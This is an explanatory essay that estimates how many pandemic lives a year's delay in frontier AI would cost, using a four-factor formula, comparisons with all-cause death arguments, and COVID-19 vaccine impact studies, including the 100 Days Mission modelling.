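# How many lives would a year's delay in frontier AI cost through weaker defenses against pandemics?

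## What does it mean to count lives lost per year of delay?

One of the main arguments against slowing AI development is that people will die whom earlier AI would have saved. Those who make this argument expect AI to speed up medical research. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made it in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023) and called such deaths a form of murder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes another passage, in which he lists pandemics, car crashes and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI can fix.

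Some supporters of a slowdown acknowledge that it would do harm. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In the same essay, he recalled that his father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. People still disagree about how much harm a delay would do and what benefits it would bring.

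Claims about lives lost per year of delay usually count deaths from every cause. The narrower question here is how many more people would die in pandemics, outbreaks of infectious disease that spread across much of the world, if the most advanced AI came a year later. These deaths are hard to count per year of delay because pandemics may be decades apart and much of what stops them has to be in place before the outbreak begins.

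### What would slow down

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which developers train with the most computing power. OpenAI's Astra, from 2026, is an example. Developers train specialized biological models on biological data for a narrow task. Google's AlphaGenome, for example, predicts how changes in DNA affect gene regulation. The distinction matters to both sides of the debate. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026), an opinion column against Amodei's proposal, complains that the political debate treats all these tools as one category, and warns that holding back medical AI as a whole would harm patients.

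Biodefense covers everything that prevents, detects or limits outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, such as testing sewage for new viruses and stockpiling masks. It also includes medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests used against an outbreak.

A year's delay means that frontier AI reaches each level of capability one year later than it otherwise would. A twelve-month halt would have that effect, and so would two years at half speed. The delays under discussion range from weeks to many years. Anthropic put off the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la IA de vanguardia*. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the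 risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Counting lives lost per year of delay makes it possible to compare delays of such different lengths, though ten years would not necessarily lose ten times as many lives as one.

### The four factors

The cost is a product of four numbers:

lives lost per year of delay = expected annual deaths × avertable share × frontier share × pass-through

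Expected annual deaths are pandemic deaths averaged over many years, including years without a pandemic. This expected value is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. For example, if each year has a 2% chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million people and a 98% chance of no pandemic, the expected toll is 1 million deaths a year, although no single year would have that toll. The estimate should assume the defenses the world already has. Otherwise, the next factor would include protection that exists today in the benefit of future tools.

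The avertable share is the fraction of those deaths that faster detection and countermeasures would prevent. It has to be an average weighted by deaths. For example, suppose better defenses would prevent 90% of the deaths in a pandemic that would otherwise kill 1 million people, and 10% in one that would otherwise kill 99 million. The plain average of the two percentages is 50%, but the defenses would prevent only about 11% of all deaths.

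Much of the disagreement about AI is about the frontier share, the fraction of that gain that would be missing without more capable frontier AI. It rests on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Here that thing is the capability of frontier models, while specialized biological models, factories and health agencies carry on as before. The frontier share includes only the gain that needs models more capable than today's. Townhall mentions an OpenAI case study in which a general-purpose frontier model already helps in the search for antibiotics, but a slowdown would not take that model away. As 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), companies could stop building anything more powerful while researchers went on using the present models, which it expects could still transform science and medicine.

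Pass-through is the number of years biodefense is delayed for each year frontier AI is delayed. A pass-through of 1 means biodefense is delayed by the same amount as AI, and 0 means it isn't delayed at all. The value depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long a project takes. If a vaccine trial takes six months, fitting out the factory takes four, and both start on the same day, then finishing the factory in one month doesn't bring the first dose any sooner, because only the trial is on the critical path.

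Long trials do not by themselves lower pass-through. If a three-year trial can start only once an AI model has designed the drug, a design that comes a year late makes the drug a year late. Pass-through is low when something else is holding up biodefense at the same time. Suppose the design is ready in 2030, the three-year trial ends in 2033, and the only suitable factory opens in 2035. If the design slips to 2031, the trial ends in 2034, still before the factory opens, so the drug is not delayed. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) makes the general point that when only some areas of progress move ahead, the areas that did not may hold them back.

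If expected deaths are 1 million a year, the avertable share is 50%, the frontier share is 20% and the pass-through is 1, then 100,000 lives are lost per year of delay. With a pass-through of 0.25, the figure is 25,000. These inputs are placeholders chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

### Delay as a shift in time

A year's delay could leave biodefense behind its normal course for a decade or more. The formula still counts only one year of lost protection, because the delay shifts the whole curve of protection later by one year.

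Let a(t) be the fraction of pandemic deaths that the defenses dependent on more capable frontier AI prevent at time t. It starts at zero and rises to a ceiling A, which is the avertable share times the frontier share, or 10% with the numbers above. If biodefense slips by δ years, protection at time t is whatever it would have been δ years earlier, a(t − δ). With D expected deaths a year, the loss over all time is

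D × ∫ [a(t) − a(t − δ)] dt = D × A × δ

To see why, we can compare the areas under the two curves up to a date T by which both have reached the ceiling. The delayed curve is the original moved to the right by δ, so its area up to T equals the original's area up to T − δ. The difference is the area under the original curve between T − δ and T. The curve is flat there, so this area is a rectangle of height A and width δ. Multiplying it by D gives the number of deaths. Since δ is the pass-through for a one-year slowdown, this is the four-factor formula again.

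The path the protection curve takes as it rises doesn't affect the count of lives lost. Suppose protection climbs steadily from 0% at the start of 2031 to 10% at the start of 2041, and an earlier slowdown delays the whole climb by a year.

| Year | Average protection without the delay | Average protection with the delay | Extra expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 0.5% | 0% | 5,000 |
| 2032 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 10,000 |
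| Each year from 2033 to 2040 | 2.5%, rising to 9.5% | one percentage point lower | 10,000 |
| 2041 | 10% | 9.5% | 5,000 |
| 2042 and after | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 100,000. If protection had jumped from zero to 10% overnight, the delay would have lowered it by the full 10 percentage points for one year, and the total would be the same.

If AI companies slow down in 2027, the people who die as a result will die between 2031 and 2041, which is one reason nobody could identify them. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects the same lag for medicine in general. He thinks even AI close to human level would be unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long trials and then take more time to reach the world at scale. The sum above gives a death in 2041 the same weight as one in 2031. An economist might discount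 the later death, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects discounting deaths just because they happen later, arguing that people count equally whenever they live.

The derivation is a special case of Ord's, which plots the value of human life at each moment as a curve over time. If all progress happens earlier by a short interval δt, humanity skips a period of that length at today's value, v₀, and gains one at the final value, v_τ, so the gain is about (v_τ − v₀) × δt. A delay of δt loses the same amount. The curve's shape and length don't affect the result, as long as its end date stays fixed.

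Ord also notes that when a development is bound to happen anyway, bringing it about now only changes when it happens. The pandemic formula likewise assumes that biodefense will reach the same ceiling with or without the slowdown. If a slowdown kept biodefense from ever reaching that ceiling, the loss would recur every year.

The more likely departure is that another route, such as specialized biological models together with more vaccine factories, reaches the same ceiling in the meantime, which would make the loss smaller. If that route delivers the full 10% from the start of 2036, the extra deaths stop at the end of 2035, and a one-year delay causes 45,000 extra deaths instead of 100,000. Frontier AI would have saved 125,000 people between 2031 and 2035, so even a much longer delay could not cause more extra deaths than that, whereas the simple formula would put a ten-year delay at a million.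 A rise in D over time would make the loss larger, because each missing point of protection then means more deaths in the later years.

### Three quantities that people confuse

In the imaginary world of these examples, one pandemic kills 50 million people, pandemics kill an average of 1 million people a year, and a year's delay causes 100,000 expected deaths. If better defenses could prevent half the deaths in the single pandemic, presenting those 25 million deaths as the toll of a year's delay would overstate it by a factor of 250.

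The third count is an average over possible futures, and the actual number of extra deaths would be far from it. The delay leaves protection one percentage point lower for about ten years. If no pandemic comes in those years, which is the likelier case at 2% a year, the delay causes no extra deaths. If one comes, about 500,000 more people die because of the delay. Ten years at 2% a year gives an average of 0.2 pandemics, and 0.2 × 500,000 is again 100,000.

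### Gross and net cost

This is a gross count, which includes the people whom better defenses would have saved but doesn't subtract any deaths that a slowdown prevents. Frontier AI may itself add to the danger. Bostrom's paper mostly favors fairly short delays, but it lists among the risks of AI near human level that specialized systems could spread the ability to produce new and more lethal bioweapons.

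The added risk goes into the sum in the same way as the benefit, with a minus sign. Let R be the expected annual pandemic deaths that more capable frontier AI would add, and ε the number of years by which the slowdown postpones them. Then

net cost = D × A × δ − R × ε

If ε is one year and R is 40,000, the net cost in the running example falls from 100,000 lives to 60,000. If R is instead 150,000, the delay saves a net 50,000 lives. The value of ε need not equal δ, because trials and factories may limit defenders while laboratory skill and materials limit an attacker.

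Ord finds the same reversal on a far larger scale. His formula for the gain from faster progress holds if humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid. If a technology that humanity develops causes its end, then advancing progress by a year brings the end forward too. In his simplest model, the advance then makes the future worse and a delay makes it better, provided that life today is worth living.

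Subtracting R × ε also assumes that the slowdown only postpones the danger. Amodei's case for a slower pace is that it gives risk prevention time to keep up. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, because whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Better safeguards developed during the year would keep saving lives after it ended. If they cut expected deaths by 10,000 a year for twenty years, they would save an expected 200,000 lives, twice the gross cost in the example. If the companies don't improve their safeguards during the year, R × ε is the only amount to subtract.

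## What figures have people given for the human cost of slowing AI?

People who estimate the deaths from slowing AI usually start with all deaths in the world, from any cause, and assume that sufficiently advanced AI would prevent nearly all of them. That gives about 60 million deaths per year of delay. Pandemics account for very little of that total, although Andreessen mentions them when he makes the argument.

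In the passage reprinted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen doesn't say how many deaths AI could prevent, how soon it would help or what kind of AI it would take. Axios quotes his view that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Fortune responded by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and by asking about the lives AI might end.

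Two opinion columns from the autumn of 2026 also oppose a slowdown without estimating the deaths it would cause. The closest figure in Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026) is an economics paper's estimate that wider use of AI could save $200–360 billion a year in healthcare. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) complains that two years after Amodei's essay on AI's enormous benefits, Americans are entitled to ask which diseases AI has cured. The column wants developers to use at least 75% of their computing power to serve users, up from less than 40% by one estimate. That would leave much less for training new models, so the plan would probably slow the frontier while directing more AI at disease.

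### Counting every death

The simplest calculation multiplies the world's annual deaths by the length of the delay in years, but estimates of annual deaths differ. Some people start from 150,000 deaths a day, which is 55 million a year. Bostrom uses 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Others start from 60 million a year, or from a death rate of 0.7% a year, which is 56 million in a world of 8 billion people. The highest estimate exceeds the lowest by about 7 million deaths a year, seven times the pandemic toll assumed in the earlier example.

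Attributing these deaths to delay assumes that AI would prevent them. The argument is that good enough medicine could prevent nearly all deaths, and that medicine is short of talented researchers. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. If AI could do their work, companies could run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them. A cure for cancer that people working alone would find in 2200 might then arrive within years of such AI being built. On this view, each day of delay could lead to as many deaths as now occur in a day.

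Some advocates of a slowdown accept that their own elderly or sick relatives may die waiting, but still want to go slowly because humanity could not recover from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Amodei's position is similar. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, he grants that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, but calls building it too fast reckless.

The all-cause method sets expected annual deaths in the four-factor formula to about 60 million and each of the other three factors to 1. Setting those three to 1 assumes that medicine could prevent every death, that only more capable AI could achieve this, and that a year's delay in AI would delay all of this prevention by a year.

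### Setting the deaths against the risk from AI

The all-cause figure can also be used to judge whether a pause is worthwhile. If 0.7% of the world's people die each year and AI would save them, a one-year pause would result in the deaths of 0.7% of the people now alive. For someone who cares only about people now alive, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

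People who agree on this test can still disagree about the pause. Some think a year's pause, taken just as companies are about to build AI that matches human researchers, would improve humanity's chances by ten percentage points or more, well above the 0.7 points the test requires. Others put the entire risk at not much more than 10%, so they doubt that any single measure could lower it by ten points. They find it plausible that a pause would lower it by more than 0.7 points, but they are skeptical of the explanations they have heard of how a pause would make AI safer.

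Another calculation applies the same method to a ten-year pause. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do, would arrive in 40 years without the pause and 50 with it. It also assumes 60 million deaths a year until then and a world population of 8 billion.

| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before AGI arrives | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
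| Chance that AGI kills everyone | 10% | 5% |
| Expected deaths from AGI | 800 million | 400 million |
| Total expected deaths | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

The pause halves the risk but still results in 200 million more deaths, so the person who made the calculation did not favor a pause, though without much confidence. The result depends on the guess about risk. Ten years of ordinary deaths come to 600 million, or 7.5% of the population, so the pause has to lower the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points to save lives overall. If it lowered the risk from 10% to 2%, it would save a net 40 million lives.

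Suppose AGI is certain to kill everyone, and a pause would only postpone that by ten years. Under this way of counting, the pause would add 600 million deaths, because people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime and everyone alive at the end still dies. But the pause would also give the world about 80 billion more years of life, which most people would surely want. Counting deaths leaves out those years, as well as the future generations who would never be born if humanity died out.

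One supporter of faster AI development would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, arguing that nearly a billion people would die in that decade. That figure looks too high, since 60 million deaths a year would total 600 million, but the same method still supports the judgment. The one-year delay would mean 60 million deaths and save an expected 800 million lives, while the ten-year delay would mean 600 million deaths and save an expected 80 million.

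### Counting years of life

Bostrom's paper avoids the problem with counting deaths by comparing years of life. It considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and asks when launching it would be best for those now alive. Without it, Bostrom assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

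(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Nearly all of this comes from curing aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

Bostrom next compares launching now with launching later, rather than never. He assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time and works out how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year removes two percentage points of risk, which adds 28 years of life expectancy (2% of 1,400). But each person also has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during the wait and so missing an 80% chance at 1,400 years. The average loss is 28 years, or 27 after counting the year lived while waiting. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and in Bostrom's table the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year removes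 five points, which adds 70 years, against a loss of less than 17. The best wait is then 9.4 years.

When Bostrom adds more realistic detail, he finds that in many scenarios it is best to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He argues that safety researchers would make their fastest progress once they had the actual system to study. A year's pause at that point would therefore improve safety more than a year's slowdown now, with about the same number of ordinary deaths.

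Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where several commenters objected that counting only the welfare of people now alive largely determines the answer in advance. Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this narrow view as the whole of ethics, but had worked out its implications because it might be part of a better view. His thresholds are therefore a poor guide to policy for anyone who cares about future generations.

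All of these calculations take the length of the delay as given. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) disputes this, arguing that AI's rapid progress depends on investment, that a pause would frighten investors away, and that restarting would be hard. If a one-year pause set AI back by ten years, the all-cause toll would be 600 million lives instead of 60 million. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

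### Would trials and other kinds of AI lower the total?

A common reply to the all-cause figure is that human trials, production and distribution hold medicine back, not research. Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, and those later steps took most of the time. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same steps.

As with pass-through, though, slow trials reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay only if something else would have held up the cure anyway. People who expect great things from AI also argue that it might shorten the trials by finding reliable ways to test drugs without human volunteers, or speed up production by coordinating factories and transport.

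The point about distribution is stronger when it concerns who gets treated. Many people already die of curable diseases because they can't pay for treatment. If that continued, AI would never prevent all of the 60 million deaths, so a year's delay would cause fewer deaths than it would if everyone could get treatment.

Others reply that medicine doesn't need general-purpose models. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is a specialized biological model, and developers could keep improving such tools while slowing frontier AI. If these tools could deliver most of the cures, little of the 60 million would depend on frontier models. Those who think general-purpose AI matters more answer that new treatments also need factories, supply chains and clinics, and that AI able to do many kinds of human work would help with all of them. They add that the same abilities make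 general-purpose AI dangerous, so developers can't keep the benefit and remove the risk. A specialized model could also be a grave threat if it were very good at designing viral genomes.

### Why these totals cannot stand for biodefense

The all-cause figure is too large for biodefense because most people die of causes other than pandemics. Bostrom observes that most of those now dying have age-related and other medical conditions. A vaccine against a new virus would not help most of them. Infectious disease is not one of the factors driving his 1,400-year estimate. He mentions it, along with accidents, as a further cause of death that superintelligence could reduce, which he gives as a reason to think the estimate is conservative.

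Taking pandemics' share of one year's deaths would not solve the problem, because pandemic deaths have to be averaged over many years. By contrast, cancer and heart disease kill people at a fairly steady rate, so one year's count is a reasonable guide to the next.

The highest acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on which deaths AI is assumed to prevent. The earlier placeholder of 1 million pandemic deaths a year, spread over 8 billion people, adds 0.0125 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of dying. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years corresponds to a total yearly chance of 2.5%. If AI ended pandemics completely and did nothing else, remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.2, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction would drop from 97% to 0.5%.

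If the only harm from a one-year pause were a year without perfect protection from pandemics, the pause would likewise have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points, instead of 0.7, to be worthwhile. A government deciding whether to slow AI would still have to consider cancer, aging and everything else AI might improve, but deaths from those causes don't belong in an argument based on pandemics.

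The timing in the all-cause calculations doesn't apply to biodefense either. In those calculations, a one-year delay means a year's delay to AI that can replace human researchers or end aging. Models only somewhat better than today's could improve biodefense long before then, and a slowdown could reduce that improvement even if it ended before anyone built AGI. A critic who thinks a cure for aging is fantasy still has to estimate that loss.

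None of these writers gives a separate figure for pandemic deaths. Bostrom comes closest. He lists defense against new bioweapons among the benefits of superintelligence, and in a reply to a LessWrong commenter he names a bad engineered pandemic among the dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. He doesn't estimate how likely such a pandemic is, how many people it would kill or how many of them AI would save.

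## How many lives did COVID-19 vaccines save, and how many more would earlier ones have saved?

COVID-19 offers the best evidence on how many pandemic deaths faster medicine can prevent. Researchers know roughly when people died, when they got vaccinated and how well the vaccines worked, so they can estimate how many more people would have died without vaccines and how many fewer with earlier ones. One group finds that vaccines saved nearly 20 million lives in their first year, while another finds that they saved 2.5 million in almost four years. This disagreement affects the avertable share in the four-factor formula, because the main estimate of what earlier vaccines would have achieved comes from the same kind of model that produced the higher figure.

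### Counting deaths that did not happen

Researchers simulate a world without vaccines because nobody can observe one. A transmission model sorts a country's people into those who can still catch the virus, those who are infected, and those who have recovered or died. Each simulated day, some people move from one group to the next. The number of new infections depends on how many people are infectious, how many are susceptible, and R_t, the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody had any immunity. R_t rises when people mix more or a more contagious variant spreads, and falls when governments close schools or limit gatherings.

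Researchers first run the model with the vaccinations that took place, adjusting R_t until the simulated deaths match the recorded ones. Then they keep that R_t and run the model again without the vaccinations. The extra deaths in the second run are the lives that vaccines saved. To study an earlier vaccine, they move the vaccinations to earlier dates instead of removing them. Suppose a country recorded 50,000 deaths, and the model gives 120,000 without vaccines and 30,000 with vaccination three months earlier. The vaccines saved 70,000 people, and the earlier start would have saved another 20,000.

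*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many lives vaccines saved in 185 countries and territories. It covers the year from December 8, 2020, when someone first received a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial, to December 8, 2021. It excludes China because the outbreak began there and its large population would have strongly affected the total.

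When they fitted the model to officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they found that 18.1 million people would have died that year without vaccines, and that vaccines prevented 14.4 million of those deaths. But many countries register only some deaths, so the team also fitted the model to excess deaths, or deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. That gave 31.4 million deaths without vaccines, of which vaccines prevented 19.8 million, or 63%. Where governments had published no figures for excess deaths, the team used estimates from *The Economist*. The choice between reported and excess deaths matters most in low-income countries, where the estimate of lives saved is about 20,000 with reported deaths and 180,000 with excess deaths.

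In another run of the model, vaccines protected the people who received them but did not slow the spread of the virus. They still prevented 15.5 million deaths, so reduced transmission accounted for about 4.3 million of the 19.8 million lives saved.

The method's main weakness is that it keeps R_t the same when vaccines are removed. In 2021, the United Kingdom and other countries lifted restrictions because so many people had been vaccinated, and R_t rose. The simulation without vaccines includes the same rise, as if governments had lifted restrictions with nobody vaccinated. In reality, they would probably have kept many restrictions, and people would have stayed at home as hospitals filled up. Some of the 19.8 million would then have survived without vaccines, but under a longer shutdown. In the model, vaccines saved 8.0 million people in high-income countries, more than three times the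 2.5 million excess deaths these countries had suffered since the pandemic began. Watson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but made no adjustment because it is so hard to predict how governments, the public and the virus would have behaved.

### Why another estimate is eight times lower

Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, criticize earlier studies for relying on strong modeling assumptions without accounting for all the uncertainty. Their main estimate is that vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million under other assumptions (Scimex, *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*). That is one life saved for every 5,400 doses (HealthDay, 2025), while the excess-death estimate of Watson and colleagues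 works out to one for every 280 doses.

The two estimates cover different periods, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. According to Particle.news' *COVID-19 Vaccination Prevented 2.53 Million Deaths Between 2020 and 2024*, 57% of the deaths prevented in the lower estimate fell in the period of Omicron, a highly contagious variant that spread around the world from the end of 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million deaths prevented before Omicron, a period close to the year that the higher estimate covers. Over similar periods, the higher estimate is therefore about 18 times the lower one.

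Indirect protection explains only a little of the difference between the two estimates. The lower one seems to count only people saved by their own vaccination, but leaving out the effect on transmission would reduce the higher one only from 19.8 million to 15.5 million.

Much of the rest comes from the method. The researchers told Medical Dialogues that they estimated how many people had died from COVID-19 and whether they had been vaccinated before infection, then compared this with modeled figures for a world without vaccines. They did not simulate how the virus would have spread, so their total leaves out the enormous waves that appear when a simulated country reopens with nobody vaccinated.

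A study of Brazil also gets a low figure without simulating the spread of the virus. Ferreira, Marquitti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme*, used deaths among people in their twenties, whom Brazil vaccinated later, to predict how many people over 60 would have died without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination saved 58,644 people over 60 between January and August 2021, or just under 3 for every 10,000 Brazilians. Watson and colleagues give an average of 44 per 10,000 for the Americas. Ferreira and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. It covers a shorter period and leaves out younger people and deaths prevented by reduced transmission, but these differences probably don't explain all of the fifteenfold gap.

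The two camps also disagree about the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. In the higher estimate, 31.4 million people would have died in one year without vaccines, out of a population of about 6.3 billion, or 0.5%. If four in five people caught the virus once, the fatality rate would have to be about 0.6%. John Ioannidis, who led the lower estimate, has argued since 2020 that the rate is well below what most modelers assume. At 0.2%, for example, the virus would kill fewer than 13 million people even if it infected everyone once, so vaccines could not have saved 19.8 million.

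But a rate that low is hard to reconcile with the excess deaths. The model's count had already reached 18 million by December 2021, even with vaccines in use. A rate of 0.2% could be right only if the estimates of excess deaths are far too high or if something other than the virus, such as missed medical care, caused many of those deaths. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that both are possible in some countries. Their model could not reproduce the estimated death tolls of recent waves in Iraq and Sudan, because too few people there were still susceptible.

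The 14.4 million estimate, which uses reported deaths, is less of an independent check than it seems. Reported deaths were less than a third of excess deaths, yet using them lowered the estimate of lives saved by only about a quarter. This is probably because, with the fatality rate held fixed, fewer deaths imply fewer past infections. More people then enter 2021 without immunity, and more of them die in the simulation without vaccines.

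The lower estimate also has problems. It relies on an average of how well vaccination prevented death across many vaccines, different numbers of doses and protection that faded with time, which the researchers warn could introduce substantial uncertainty and bias. It also leaves out the benefit of vaccines allowing schools and businesses to reopen with few deaths.

The 19.8 million is best read as how many more people would have died if the world had reopened on the same schedule without vaccines. The 2.5 million is closer to a minimum for the number of people saved by their own doses. If governments and the public had reacted to the lack of a vaccine, the number of extra deaths would probably have been between the two.

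### Vaccinating the world from April 2020

The more useful comparison is between the vaccines of December 2020 and the same vaccines sooner, because future biodefense will not start from a world without vaccines. In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, set out the 100 Days Mission, the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated how meeting that goal would have changed the COVID-19 pandemic in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*.

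Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier global estimate, and they used an extended version of its model that adds booster doses and lets protection fade. They fitted it to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, again excluding China. In their main scenario, vaccination begins on April 20, 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Each country starts 232 days earlier than it did and then vaccinates at its historical pace. This assumes that factories could have supplied as many doses in April 2020 as they did that December, which would have required more than designing a vaccine quickly. The scenario doesn't include the further gains that detecting the outbreak sooner would have brought.

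The earlier start prevents 8.33 million more deaths by the end of 2021 (uncertainty range 7.70 to 8.68 million). The researchers put this at 57% of excess deaths in the period, which implies a total of about 14.6 million. The 2022 study estimated 18 million for almost the same period. Largely the same team produced both studies, so a gap of more than 3 million suggests that the death toll itself is uncertain. The narrow range around 8.33 million does not reflect that uncertainty.

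The figure of 8.33 million assumes that countries keep every restriction for as long as they actually did, despite having vaccines eight months sooner. Barnsley and colleagues also tested two schedules for lifting restrictions in response to the vaccines. On the faster one, once governments have vaccinated 80% of adults in high-income countries or 80% of people over 60 elsewhere, they lift all restrictions over two months. On the slower one, they reopen schools first and lift the other restrictions over the following six months. The researchers combined each schedule with two further improvements. In one, vaccine supply never runs short and every country can start vaccinating on April 20. In the other, better health systems and fairer distribution allow every country to vaccinate at least 40% of its people in the first year.

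| What happens to restrictions | Deaths prevented by earlier vaccines alone | Deaths prevented with better manufacturing and health systems too |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in reality | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Lifted gradually, schools first | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
| Lifted within two months | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

These results range from 39% to 75% of the 14.6 million deaths. The last column gives totals, so with restrictions as in reality, better manufacturing and health systems save 2.7 million people on top of the 8.33 million saved by faster vaccines alone. Barnsley and colleagues think the 11.01 million is unlikely, because governments with that many vaccines would have reopened sooner. The same reasoning applies to the 8.33 million, the figure usually quoted, so 5.8 to 7.1 million is more believable for vaccine speed alone. That range means fewer lives saved,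 but the average country spends 70 fewer days under restrictions on the faster schedule.

More than half of the 8.33 million lives saved are in lower-middle-income countries such as India.

| Countries by income | Additional deaths prevented | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.33 million | 1.10 |
| Upper-middle | 1.94 million | 1.70 |
| Lower-middle | 4.80 million | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.26 million | 0.41 |

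Rich countries gain less from earlier vaccines because they had already vaccinated most people before they reopened. In many poorer countries, vaccines came too late for the Delta variant, which caused a huge wave in India in the spring of 2021. The poorest countries gain least because their populations are young and less likely to die of COVID-19. They also vaccinate slowly in the main scenario, which keeps each country's historical pace.

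CEPI, which paid for the study, had an interest in finding that its goal was worthwhile. The researchers say they had full freedom in designing the study. One of them is an unpaid member of a CEPI scientific advisory board. Their paper gives the lower figures as well as the highest. In LSHTM's *The 100 Days Mission*, Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist who was not involved in the study, points out that more than 6 million people would have died in the first two years even if the goal had been met. He argues for better ways to control an outbreak while the vaccine is being developed.

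The researchers give several reasons the true number could differ. Knowing a vaccine was coming, governments might have imposed stricter measures until it arrived, or the public might have relaxed too soon. Earlier vaccination could have slowed the evolution of new variants, or it could have made a variant as good at evading immunity as Omicron appear sooner, which would probably have reduced the gain. The count also stops at the end of 2021, so it misses most of the benefit to countries such as New Zealand, which kept the virus out until later.

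Even if the lower estimate of lives saved is right and 19.8 million is too high, this model has less room to exaggerate the gain from earlier vaccines. That gain can't exceed about 14.6 million, because earlier vaccines could only have prevented deaths that happened. The 19.8 million has no similar cap, since it counts deaths in a simulated wave, which can be almost any size. If the estimate of excess deaths is roughly right, the result depends mainly on how many of the people who died would have gotten a vaccine in time.

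### What one day is worth

Dividing 8.33 million lives by 232 days gives about 36,000 lives saved for each day sooner that vaccines arrive. With restrictions lifted early, the figure is between 25,000 and 31,000. A day's delay in AI development would lead to this many more deaths only if a pandemic like COVID-19 were under way and the delay held up its vaccine by a full day.

The average also conceals large differences between one day and another. Let m(t) be the number of people who would die on day t if nobody had been vaccinated, and p(t) the fraction of those deaths that vaccination prevents. If the whole campaign starts a day earlier, protection on day t is what it would have been a day later, p(t + 1), so the number of extra lives saved is

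∫ m(t) × [p(t + 1) − p(t)] dt

This is the earlier calculation for a delay in biodefense, except that the daily death toll now varies. The part in square brackets is the protection that one day of vaccination adds. Starting a day earlier therefore saves more lives if people get their doses while many others are dying than if they get them during a lull. Suppose a campaign raises protection from zero to 60%. If 5,000 people a day would die without vaccination during the campaign, starting a day earlier saves 3,000 lives. At 200 deaths a day, it saves 120. The formula counts only direct protection. Vaccines that slow the virus's spread also reduce later values of m(t), especially if people get them before a wave builds up.

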